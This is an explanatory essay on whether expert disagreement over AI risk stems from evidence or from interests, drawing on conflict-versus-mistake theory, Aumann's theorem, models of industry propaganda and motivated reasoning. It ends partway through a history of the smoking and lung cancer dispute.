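# Are disagreements over AI risk driven more by evidence or by interests?

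## What does it mean for a dispute to be driven by evidence or by interests, and how could an outsider tell?

AI risk usually means the harm that artificial intelligence might do to people, now or in the future. It covers job losses, misinformation, deliberate misuse and existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting collapse. Experts disagree most about existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts the chance that AI will cause one at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with these two estimates to motivate its survey of AI experts. Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, from the research organisation FAR.AI,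 found more opposition than the interviewers expected to the field's traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals.

The experts also disagree about how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and so about what to do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares what LeCun and Yampolskiy said in long podcast interviews. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually, leaving time to develop countermeasures at each step. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he thinks a failure at that stage would allow no second chance. Building systems and fixing problems as they appear makes sense if the problems arrive slowly and engineers can correct them, but if permanent control is impossible, the obvious precaution is not to build such systems. Others, who call for "responsible development", regard the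 argument about extinction as a diversion from nearer harms such as lost jobs and misinformation.

### Two readings of a lasting dispute

A dispute is driven by evidence if it persists mainly because some parties are mistaken or uninformed, so that better evidence would settle it. It is driven by interests if it persists mainly because the parties stand to gain or lose different things, whatever the facts are.

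Both explanations have defenders in the case of AI. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned, which is consistent with disagreement caused by missing information. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) puts much more weight on vested interests, mostly financial ones. It argues that they heavily shape the debate and lead to groupthink and motivated reasoning (sincere reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to be true).

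The two readings are narrower versions of a distinction about politics in general that the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander popularised in his 2018 essay *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, crediting a commenter on his blog for the idea. As he describes them, mistake theorists treat politics like medicine. They see society as a patient that all the doctors want to cure, though the doctors disagree about the diagnosis. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between groups with different interests. They think debate has at most a minor clarifying role, as when an employee asks the boss for a raise and both know that they are on opposite sides and that the result depends mostly on who has more power.

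Alexander then split each outlook into an easy and a hard version. An easy mistake theorist blames stupid people for simple errors, while a hard one thinks the questions are complicated and the evidence is still thin, as with the conflicting studies of the minimum wage. An easy conflict theorist sees villains, while a hard one sees a clash between worldviews that each make sense to the people who hold them.

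Alexander thought conflict theory was less helpful than mistake theory, and Ngo (2018) disputed this within a month in *In defence of conflict theory*. By then Alexander had already softened the contrast, writing in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) that both theories look ridiculous at the extremes and that everyone combines them in some proportion. His caricature of a mistake theorist was someone who thinks tobacco executives deny that smoking causes cancer because they happen to interpret health statistics differently. One of his readers suggested applying the labels to particular situations and debates rather than to people or ideologies. That seems right, because someone can consistently attribute the dispute over tobacco to interests and a dispute over interest rates to different readings of the evidence.

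### Values, starting assumptions and group loyalty

A disagreement can persist despite a great deal of evidence even when nobody has a stake in it, sometimes because people hold different values. Koçak and colleagues give the example of Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda has measurements showing that such companions reduce loneliness. Huberman does not dispute them, but he questions whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good she claims to be measuring. Kuyda has a commercial stake, but Huberman's objection would be just as strong if she ran a charity, and more data on loneliness would not answer it.

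People also start from different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. Suppose two people put the probability of a danger at 50% and 1%, and then both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Correct updating takes the first person to about 91% and the second to about 9%. They still differ by more than 80 percentage points, although neither has made an error or has anything to gain.

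Alexander himself came to favour group loyalty as the explanation. In a later essay, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, he argues that material interest is too weak to drive most political disagreement. A rich person who would save $50,000 from a tax cut has little selfish reason to campaign for it, since a million others want the same cut and one more campaigner hardly changes the odds. Material interest doesn't explain the fight over vaccines either, because parents who wrongly refuse them gain nothing and put their own children at risk. Alexander argues that people instead support positions that make them and their group feel good, and that they sincerely believe the arguments they give.

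Alexander notes that the free-rider argument doesn't apply to people or organisations powerful enough to change the outcome by themselves. This exception matters a lot for AI, where a few companies have much of what is at stake and can each afford their own lobbyists. His argument is therefore a decent reason to doubt that interests drive ordinary voters' opinions, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they drive a large developer's.

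### How people can agree on the facts and still oppose each other

The interest reading is easiest to see in a small calculation. Suppose a developer and a bystander are considering a precaution, say a long delay before the release of a new system, that would remove some danger completely. Let p be the probability of the harm without the delay, L the loss that each of them would suffer from it, and C the cost of the delay to whichever of them is deciding. On average the delay saves that party pL. A party that weighs averages will favour the delay when pL is greater than C, which is to say when

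$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A party's decision threshold is C/L. Suppose L is 100 for both the bystander and the developer. With a delay, C is 1 for the bystander, who gets a useful product slightly later, and 20 for the developer, who loses sales and its lead. The threshold is then 1% for the bystander and 20% for the developer.

| Probability of harm (p) | Average loss avoided (pL) | Bystander, cost 1 | Developer, cost 20 |
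| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | opposes delay | opposes delay |
| 5% | 5 | favours delay | opposes delay |
| 10% | 10 | favours delay | opposes delay |
| 25% | 25 | favours delay | favours delay |

At 5%, the two oppose each other even though they agree on every fact. Research that doubled the estimate to 10% would be important but wouldn't change the dispute. Research that raised the estimate to 25% or lowered it to 0.5% would end it. So evidence can settle even a pure conflict of interest if it moves p out of the gap between the two thresholds, and a wider gap requires a larger change in p.

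Bargaining can also resolve the conflict, at least for part of the range. At 12%, the bystander gains 11 from the delay after costs and the developer loses 8, so both would be better off if the bystander paid the developer 9 or 10. Such a deal is possible only above 10.5%. At 5%, for example, the bystander gains only 4 and the developer loses 15. The essay *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* separates the size of the joint gain from its division, and suggests that bargaining position may decide which theory a party voices. Those who expect to be in a strong position later will say "let's agree on what is best overall and discuss shares afterwards", while those who expect to be in a weak one will want the shares settled before they cooperate. An appeal to the common good can therefore be a negotiating tactic even when it is correct.

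The example assumes that the delay removes all of the danger and that both parties set the loss, L, at 100. If the delay removes only half of the danger, both thresholds double, so the parties can also have a factual dispute about whether the precaution works. Their values can differ too. Someone who counts the loss to future generations might set L at 2,000, and would then accept the developer's cost of 20 at any probability above 1%, which is the bystander's threshold.

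The parties may argue in public only about probability when their dispute is over who should bear a cost, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell what is driving them. If the true probability is 5%, the developer would be better off if everyone believed it was below 1%, and the bystander would be better off if the developer believed it was above 20%. Each has a reason to misstate p, or to come to sincerely believe a convenient figure.

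### Does lasting disagreement show that somebody is biased?

A well-known argument that it does starts from a theorem of the mathematician Robert Aumann. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann considered two people who have the same prior but receive different private information about an event. Each uses that information to revise the probability they assign to the event, and the revised probability is called a posterior. He proved that if their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann also gives an example in which each person merely knows the other's posterior, and there the posteriors can differ.

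The proof starts with the set of all situations consistent with the common knowledge of the two people, here called Mary and John. Mary's private information divides this set into cells. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it is the same number in every cell. The probability of the event over the whole set is an average over the cells, so it is also that number. The same reasoning applies to John's posterior. The set and the prior are the same for both people, so the event has only one probability over the set, and both posteriors must equal it.

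Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Mary and John both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each makes one private toss. Mary gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while John gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had made several tosses without the other knowing how many, one exchange might not be enough. The theorem implies that they would keep revising and exchanging figures until the figures matched, without needing to show each other the evidence.

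Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, turned this into a charge of dishonesty against nearly everyone. In their example, John and Mary both see a car speed away, and John takes it for an old tan Ford while Mary takes it for a newer brown Chevy. If Mary wants only the truth, she has no good reason to trust her own glimpse more than John's just because it was hers. They review later results showing that the conclusion still holds when people are a little unsure of each other's honesty, or have many irrational habits but also a rational core that tries to correct for them. They also point out that a rational Mary could not predict whether John's next estimate would be above or below the one she had just given, whereas real people make such predictions about each other all the time.

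Cowen and Hanson argue that people disagree because they have priors that favour themselves. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists who answered expected to become one of the top ten leaders in the field. They call the resulting disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break a standard of reasoning they apply when they criticise others, not that anyone is lying.

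Even if all of this is right, it gives little support to the view that interests drive the disagreement. Overrating one's own judgement is a bias, but two researchers with no money at stake could both do it and keep disagreeing indefinitely.

Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that the argument also has a gap, because the theorem fails without a common prior. The people in the earlier example who began at 50% and 1% can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. How serious this is depends on whether reasonable people can have different priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists who accept personal tastes have been so unwilling to accept personal probabilities. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, replied by asking where the priors came from. Two astronomers with the same data might disagree about whether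 the universe is finite or infinite because their priors differ. Given a consistency condition between people's priors and their beliefs about how they acquired them, Hanson shows that neither astronomer can believe the two priors were just as likely to have been swapped. Each has to think that the process behind his own prior tracked the truth, and that the process behind his colleague's did so only to the extent that it followed his own. That is hard to believe if the priors came from something like a genetic lottery.

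Hanson's reply works well against priors that people simply happen to have, but less well for AI risk, where the parties can explain where their instincts came from and disagree about which source is better. One has spent twenty years building machine learning systems, and another has spent twenty years thinking about how very capable agents would behave. Hanson would count that experience as information the two should pool. But nobody can convey twenty years of experience in a conversation, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show whose instincts are sound.

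Aumann noted from the start that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities. He said this might be taken as evidence against common priors, but that such people might instead suspect each other of systematic errors. He also reported a suggestion from the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. Lasting disagreement is therefore weak evidence of bias, and an outsider can learn almost nothing from it about who is biased or whether their interests are the cause.

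### Four tests

An outsider needs to distinguish between intellectual and politicized scepticism. People express intellectual scepticism to understand a question better, and politicized scepticism to achieve something else, such as avoiding regulation. A single statement can serve both purposes, and people can also raise alarm for ulterior purposes.

The most direct test is to compare private statements with public ones. If a company puts the chance of a danger at 10% in internal memos while its spokespeople call the same danger science fiction, its public doubt is politicized, and published research will not change what the spokespeople say. Outsiders usually learn of private statements through lawsuits, leaks or former employees, often years late. Public statements alone are not enough, because the reasoning people express may not match the private reasoning behind their opinions, as Koçak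 and colleagues say of their own material, podcast transcripts. Even when private and public statements match, interests may still have shaped the opinion. Cowen and Hanson observe that most people in a disagreement believe most of what they say, so someone whose salary has shaped an opinion will usually repeat it in private.

For that reason, it helps to test whether conclusions follow funding once study quality is held constant, since this does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Alexander's original essay gives a good example, although he used it to defend open debate. A doctor recommends a Pfizer drug, and the patient later learns that Pfizer owns the hospital, fires doctors who prescribe other companies' drugs and suppresses studies of side effects. The doctor may still be sincere. One of Alexander's critics replied that this is as clear a case for conflict theory as anyone could imagine.

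To apply the test to research, suppose that 80% of company-funded studies find a product safe but only 40% of independent studies do. The difference alone shows little, since companies might pay for larger and better studies, or for studies of different questions. The comparison has to be between studies with similar samples, controls and outcome measures. If the gap remains, something connected with the money is affecting the results that reach the public. Researchers might be under pressure, or the funder might share only the genuine findings that favour its side. The funder might also pick researchers who already agree with it, in which case the public sees a skewed sample of opinion even though nobody has changed their mind for money.

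A third thing to check is whether people change their positions when new evidence arrives. If evidence drives the dispute, they should, at least if they are paying attention. Although Alexander emphasizes psychology, he thinks this happens fairly often, citing a long public debate on the origin of COVID-19 that changed many people's minds. But this test is the easiest to misread. In the threshold example, the developer's estimate can double from 5% to 10% while its policy stays the same, so an outsider should ask for probabilities as well as policies. People with different priors can also update correctly and remain far apart. And Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) note in *Diverging Opinions* that people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and grow more polarized over time, so a move in the wrong direction is not enough to show that someone has a stake in the dispute.

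The test works better if the parties name their cruxes beforehand, meaning the questions whose answers would change their view of the main issue. If someone names a crux, the answer turns out not to support their position, and they then defend the same policy with a new argument, an outsider has fairly good reason to be suspicious.

The remaining test is whether positions move when the stakes change but the evidence does not. Suppose a subsidy cuts the developer's cost from 20 to 4. Its threshold falls to 4%, so at an unchanged probability of 5% it should now support the delay. Ordinary self-interest would explain that shift, but a change in its stated estimate of the danger would be more revealing. Cowen and Hanson remark that payoffs can change what a rational person does without changing what that person believes. If the estimate rises just as the cost of admitting the danger falls, it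 was probably never based on the evidence alone.

Alexander describes a real case in which people's financial stakes changed but their positions barely moved. In 2017 the US government capped a federal deduction for state and local taxes, which by his estimate cost well-paid professionals in high-tax states about 5% of their salaries. He saw no protest marches, and the Democratic Party, which many of those professionals support, kept the cap when it returned to power. The case is a reason not to assume that people vote according to their financial interests. But Alexander relies on his impression of the news and cites no polling on the cap itself, and the people affected were a large, scattered group, the kind that free-riding weakens most.

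A researcher who leaves a company and then begins to warn about its products has lost a financial stake, but now has different colleagues and perhaps a book to sell. The researcher may also have resigned because of worries they already had. To tell whether the worries came before the change in interests, an outsider would want statements dated from before the researcher left.

### Why a motive does not make a claim false

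A party that does badly on all four tests may still be right, because wanting people to believe a claim doesn't make it untrue. A reader of *Conflict Vs. Mistake* illustrated this with a story borrowed from the essay. Rich men who want to block a minimum wage law pay scientists to argue that it would somehow make the Yellowstone volcano erupt. The public sees the rich men gloating and feels comfortable ignoring the argument, but then Yellowstone erupts and thousands die.

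A speaker's motive affects how much their word counts as evidence. If a developer would call its system safe whether or not it was, its assurance carries no information, and a listener who thought the chance of danger was 5% should still think so. People often treat such an assurance as a sign of danger, but that is a mistake unless developers of dangerous systems are more likely to give it than developers of safe ones. Others can check any data or arguments that come with the assurance, whatever the motive behind them, but when the source has an interest they should also ask what it left out.

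This applies to people who warn about AI as much as to people who offer reassurance. One of Alexander's critics, quoted in his follow-up post, imagined dismissing him as a paid mouthpiece by citing the $1,627,000 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had received from the investor Peter Thiel. The critic thought this would be useless without also showing people that Alexander was wrong. Alexander replied that his only formal ties to the institute were his donations and a few weeks of minor writing work five years earlier. The critic's reasoning would still hold if Alexander had been on the institute's payroll.

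## How can interests mislead people when every reported finding is true?

An interested party can mislead a careful audience by choosing which true findings to report. The people it misleads may have no stake in the matter. They are mistaken, as the evidence reading holds, and the full evidence would correct them, but someone else's interests keep them from seeing it.

### A propagandist who passes on only real studies

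*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of how interests can mislead people with true findings. Scientists in the model choose between two options, such as two treatments for the same disease. They know that the old option succeeds half the time. The new one is slightly better, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new option is better. In every round, those who favour it try it a fixed number of times, while the rest use the old option, which produces no new evidence. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

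The policymakers run no trials. They start out sceptical of the new option and revise their beliefs based on what some of the scientists tell them. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and wants policymakers to prefer the old option. In a dispute over a dangerous product, the new option might be to restrict the product and the old one to leave it alone.

The propagandist's first strategy is selective sharing, passing on only the genuine findings that favour one side. In each round, the propagandist looks for studies in which the new option happened to do badly and sends them to the policymakers. The scientists never hear from the propagandist, and none of them does bad work. Even so, under many settings the scientists all became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers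 lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

A small example shows how correct reasoning can lead to such a result. Suppose that the new option succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and that a reader considers the two equally likely. Each success is 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 60%, and each failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is 40%. A study with k successes in 10 trials therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by

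$$\frac{1.5^{k}}{1.5^{10-k}} = 1.5^{2k-10}$$

Five studies might come out as follows.

| Study | Successes in 10 trials | Odds for 60% multiplied by | Probability of 60% after the studies so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.25 | 92% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.25 | 96% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.44 | 92% |

A reader who sees all five studies ends up at about 92%, while one who sees only the fifth falls from 50% to about 31%. The fifth study is as sound as the others, and studies like it are common. Even if the true rate is 60%, about 17% of ten-trial studies will have fewer than five successes.

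### When selective sharing works

Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist over the policymakers' beliefs. The example shows roughly who wins. If each factor of 1.5 in the odds counts as one point, a study with six successes is worth +2 and a study with four is worth −2. If the true rate is 60%, the average study is worth +2. Twenty scientists will produce about 3.3 studies per round with fewer than five successes, together worth about −9.4 points, and the propagandist sends all of these to every policymaker. A policymaker who listens to four scientists gets +8 from them and drifts towards the wrong answer, while listening to five gives +10, enough to drift slowly towards the right one.

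The propagandist's job is much easier when the options are closer together. If the rate is either 55% or 45%, and 55% is correct, then by the same calculation a policymaker must listen to 16 of the 20 scientists. This agrees with the simulations, in which policymakers did better when the options were further apart and when they heard from more of the scientists.

A larger scientific community doesn't necessarily help. If the number of scientists in the 60% example doubles to 40 and the policymaker still has time for only five, those five supply the same +10 points per round, but the propagandist can now supply almost −19. Weatherall and colleagues found that adding scientists often made policymakers' beliefs worse for this reason.

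Larger studies usually help because they mislead less often. If the true success rate is 60%, about 6% of fifty-trial studies and under 2% of hundred-trial studies will show success in fewer than half their trials. In the simulations, policymakers did better when a fixed number of trials was divided among a few large studies rather than many small ones. Larger studies don't always help, though, because one that does mislead is more convincing. When the new option was better by only about a tenth of a percentage point, misleading results even became more frequent as studies grew, across all the study sizes Weatherall and colleagues examined.

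Slow agreement among scientists can also help the propagandist. Earlier work with similar models found that prolonged disagreement often benefits scientists, because it stops them from settling too early on a wrong answer. But if the propagandist has more influence than the scientists, each extra round of debate gives the propagandist more misleading studies to share.

### Producing evidence, and balancing it

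The second strategy is biased production, which means running or funding studies and publishing only the favourable ones. The propagandist runs honest trials with the same methods as everyone else, but gets more favourable results by splitting them into smaller studies. For example, a propagandist might oppose a new option that works 60% of the time and have 1,000 trials to run. A single large study would almost certainly support the new option, leaving nothing to publish. A hundred ten-trial studies would yield about 17 that point against it. A thousand one-trial studies would yield about 400 failures, and a policymaker who saw only those would think the new option never worked. Nobody would take one-trial studies seriously, so in practice the propagandist would choose the smallest size that still looks credible.

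Under biased production, having more scientists always helps policymakers, because the propagandist doesn't use independent studies. But Weatherall and colleagues argue that selective sharing is often the better strategy for an industry, especially if the field is large and the question is hard. Selective sharing costs little, and nobody can dismiss the studies as the work of the industry's own scientists.

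Checks for fraud and poor methods catch neither biased production nor selective sharing. A rule that every trial must be published would stop biased production, but selective sharing works even when scientists publish everything. The defence against selective sharing is a meta-analysis, which looks at all the studies together, but it only helps if policymakers read it.

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987 US policy required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving different views roughly equal time. Weatherall and colleagues modelled this by replacing the propagandist with a journalist who is the policymakers' only source and reports one result for each side in every round, repeating an old one if necessary. They compared this with reporting two random results and with reporting everything. Policymakers'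 beliefs were never more accurate with the even-handed journalist than with the alternatives, and were often much less accurate. Because results in favour of the better option tend to be stronger, the policymakers still moved towards the truth, but slowly. In the 60% example, one favourable and one unfavourable study are together worth about +1 on average, while two studies chosen at random are worth +4.

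### How much the model depends on naive policymakers

The model may make the propagandist look stronger than a real one would be, partly because policymakers count some studies twice, once when they hear about them from the scientist who ran them and again when they hear about them from the propagandist. In the table above, hearing the fifth study another three times would take the reader from 92% back to 50%. Weatherall and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that repetition does make evidence more influential. When they removed it, they found a similar pattern, but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who heard from many scientists. In the rough calculation for 55%, a policymaker who never counts a study twice needs to hear from nine of the 20 scientists instead of 16.

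A more serious objection is that the policymakers never discount what an interested source tells them. If the reader who saw only the fifth study knows that there were five and that the source passes on every one with fewer than five successes, the reader can infer that the other four had at least five successes each. The probability that the success rate is 60% then rises to about 92%, the same as for someone who read all five. Selective sharing may therefore not mislead anyone who understands it perfectly, but few people know how many studies exist or exactly how a source selects them. A reader who ignores the source stays at 50%, which is better than the 31% reached by taking the fifth study at face value but still far from 92%. Weatherall and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources left a community permanently polarized.

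The model therefore shows that selective sharing can mislead people who reason well but trust too easily. Historians would have to determine whether it did so in a particular dispute.

### Paying honest scientists who already agree

Companies can also change what scientists as a group believe without changing any individual's mind. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use the term "industrial selection" for funding more work by researchers whose methods already tend to give favourable results.

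The main case is a class of drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Doctors hoped that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown, who had proposed the hypothesis, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and his group at Harvard measured whether patients survived. Morganroth and Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded studies like theirs and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts.

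Arrhythmia suppression gradually became the usual measure of success, even among researchers with no industry funding. Then in 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with industry, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial.

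The history can't rule out that the money influenced these researchers unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner also built a model in which funding has no effect on anyone's judgement. It has 20 scientists with different methods, some of which make a harmful drug look better than no treatment. A company funds scientists whose methods make its drug look good. The funded scientists can then run more trials, which gives them more influence over their colleagues and makes newcomers more likely to learn their methods. Suppose one scientist retires, a newcomer takes the open place, and the other 19 each run 75 trials per round. If the company pays three of them to run another 100 each, the chance that the newcomer learns from one of the three rises from 16% to 30%.

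In Holman and Bruner's model, company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the chance further. Funding didn't have this effect if everyone used the same method. Holman and Bruner then added a public agency that funded the most productive scientists. This made things worse, because company money had helped some of those scientists become productive. The agency helped only when it ignored company-funded trials in choosing whom to fund. One weakness of the model is that its scientists never compare the methods with each other, though real cardiologists eventually did.

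Most rules about conflicts of interest don't prevent industrial selection. Holman and Bruner argue that even perfect compliance with guidelines recommending protection for whistle-blowers, freedom to publish, several sources of funding and independent oversight would not have removed this threat. Two of the four tests described earlier would also miss it, because the researchers say in private what they say in public and their positions don't change when the money arrives. The funding test could miss it too if it compared only studies that use the same outcome measure. That is normally a sensible precaution, but in the heart drug case the bias came from the choice of outcome measure.

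### True findings about something else

A company can also draw attention away from its product by promoting accurate research on other causes or harms. O'Connor and Freeborn call this "industrial distraction" in their 2025 paper of that name. Their main example is Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and body weight, partly through a group called the Global Energy Balance Network. Scientists who objected worried that good research on exercise would shift the blame for obesity from soda to inactivity. They did not accuse anyone of fraud or bad research. The tobacco industry's research committee similarly promoted the work of a scientist who had shown that asbestos causes lung cancer.

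O'Connor and Freeborn use a causal model to show how a rational reader might respond. In a preprint of the article (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2024), the reader starts out thinking that a population has an 80% chance of high soda intake and, independently, an 80% chance of high inactivity. The reader puts the chance of a rise in obesity at 10% if neither is present, 80% if only one is, and 90% if both are. These figures make the overall chance of a rise about 84%.

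New research then convinces the reader that inactivity matters more, so that the chance is 90% with inactivity alone and 95% with both. Suppose the reader still puts the overall chance at 83.6%, to be exact, and the chance with neither cause at 10%. The only figure left to adjust is x, the chance of a rise with soda alone:

$$0.04(0.1) + 0.16(0.9) + 0.16x + 0.64(0.95) = 0.836$$

This gives x = 0.5. Soda's estimated effect in an active population has dropped from 80% to 50%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about soda. Statisticians call this "explaining away", which means that when one cause accounts for more of an outcome, less of it is left to attribute to the other.

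The result depends heavily on what the reader holds fixed. Someone who kept the figure for soda at 80% would conclude that the overall chance of a rise in obesity was higher, at about 88%. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that the problem has no single answer without such assumptions. And if 80% was too high to begin with, the drop to 50% might be an improvement. They reply that companies choose causes the public has neglected, and leave people with too much information about those causes and too little about the company's product. That is plausible, but it means that the harm comes from an imbalance in what people hear, which is an assumption of the calculation and not a result of it.

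*Causal Persuasion* (2026), a more recent formal study, gives a reason to think that there are limits to how far omission can mislead people. It considers a sender who hides some variables and proposes a causal story about the rest. If the receiver accepts only stories that fit the data on the revealed variables, the sender can't hide a real direct link between two of them. For example, a reader with complete data on soda and obesity couldn't come to believe that the two were unconnected. But the result is about whether a link exists, and a company may only need people to doubt how strong it is.

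Competition between industries can also limit the damage. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease, so the public could at least hear from two well-funded sides. There is no such rival when every company in an industry sells the product in question. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies have shifted research away from the design of their products and towards the behaviour of users. Some critics similarly argue that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from harms happening now.

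Interested parties can also distract policymakers by promoting research on a policy's side effects. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit worth 1 and a 50% chance of causing an equal harm. Its expected value is 0.3. If accurate research on the harm raises its probability to 90%, the expected value falls to −0.1, and a policymaker who hears nothing new about the benefits will drop the policy. Dropping it is reasonable if the research is representative, but a mistake if someone promoted the research because it covered the only aspect of the policy that looked bad.

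Fact-checking can't detect distraction, because the facts are correct. A meta-analysis of the promoted research can't detect it either, because even a perfect review of exercise studies contains nothing about soda. O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that a public body could collect industry's research money and decide where it goes, or that the law could require companies to supply context. Under such a law, Coca-Cola could promote findings about exercise only alongside findings about soda and diabetes. They admit that industry would try to influence the public body and that free-speech protections make the legal requirement difficult.

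### When people select the evidence for themselves

People can also mislead themselves with true facts, even when nobody else chooses their evidence. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion, rather than an accurate one, search their memories for facts and rules that support it. They don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted the opposite conclusion. For example, students who want to believe that they will do well may remember more of their successes than their failures. Because each remembered fact may be true and the argument may look sound, they have an "illusion of objectivity".

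Kunda thought that motivated reasoning had limits. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. This suggests that motivated reasoning does the most damage where the evidence is thin or mixed. It would also help a propagandist, because misleading studies give motivated readers the evidence they need to make their case.

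Critics in the 1970s argued that people's self-serving conclusions might come from their earlier beliefs rather than their wishes. Assigning people to sides at random is one way to separate the two. Economists and legal scholars did this with undergraduates and law students, who worked in pairs as the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was claiming $100,000 from a driver. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case and knew that the other had read them too. They then predicted what a judge with the same materials had awarded and said what settlement would be fair. On average, participants leaned towards their own side on both questions, and pairs whose answers were further apart were less likely to settle. Because sides were assigned at random, earlier beliefs are unlikely to explain this bias, which affected a factual prediction as well as judgments of fairness.

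Legal training does not seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a related experiment with 468 students from twelve US law schools, note that earlier research had found it in lawyers as well as law students. But a simulated lawsuit gives people a role to play as well as something to gain, so it can't show that money alone would have the same effect. Psychologists disagree about whether material incentives bias reasoning directly or only when a belief is part of someone's identity, as it can be with climate change, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists this as an open question. An AI researcher who dismisses a danger might be protecting a salary or a sense of having spent a career on something good.

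Disclosure rules and promises of honesty do little against motivated reasoning, because the people affected believe they are being objective. Asking people to justify their judgements to others can reduce some biases, but in experiments that Kunda reviewed, it worked only when participants knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Those participants had no preferred conclusion, so the method might not work on people with a stake. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which information changed motivated beliefs, especially when the scientific consensus was clear, but they add that providing more of it often has only a small effect.

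## What settled the dispute over smoking and disease?

During the 1950s, scientists argued about whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, and by the mid-1960s the evidence had persuaded nearly all of them. Governments and cigarette companies argued for decades longer about what to do about smoking, and further evidence had much less effect on that argument.

### How the scientists came to agree

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected tobacco or polluted air. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases. Doll and Hill matched the two groups by sex and age and, in most cases, by hospital.

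Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. Among the smokers, 26% of the men with cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the men without it.

The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking. But 209 of the patients they believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. The smoking habits recorded for these people matched those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' beliefs can't explain the result. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important cause, partly because they could not think of anything that would lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease decades later.

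R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and one of the founders of modern statistics, proposed two ways that smoking and lung cancer could be linked without smoking causing the disease. In letters reprinted in his pamphlet *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), he suggested that the same genes might incline people to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer, or that the early stages of the disease might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke. Data on German twins gave the genetic theory some support, since smoking habits clearly differed in 24% of identical pairs but in 51% of fraternal pairs. When a critic replied that identical twins might copy each other, Fisher pointed to 27 identical pairs who had grown up apart, 23 of whom had similar habits.

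Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, criticised a newer kind of study that followed smokers and non-smokers over several years. He suspected that the non-smokers in these studies were unusually healthy to begin with, so their low death rates might have nothing to do with tobacco.

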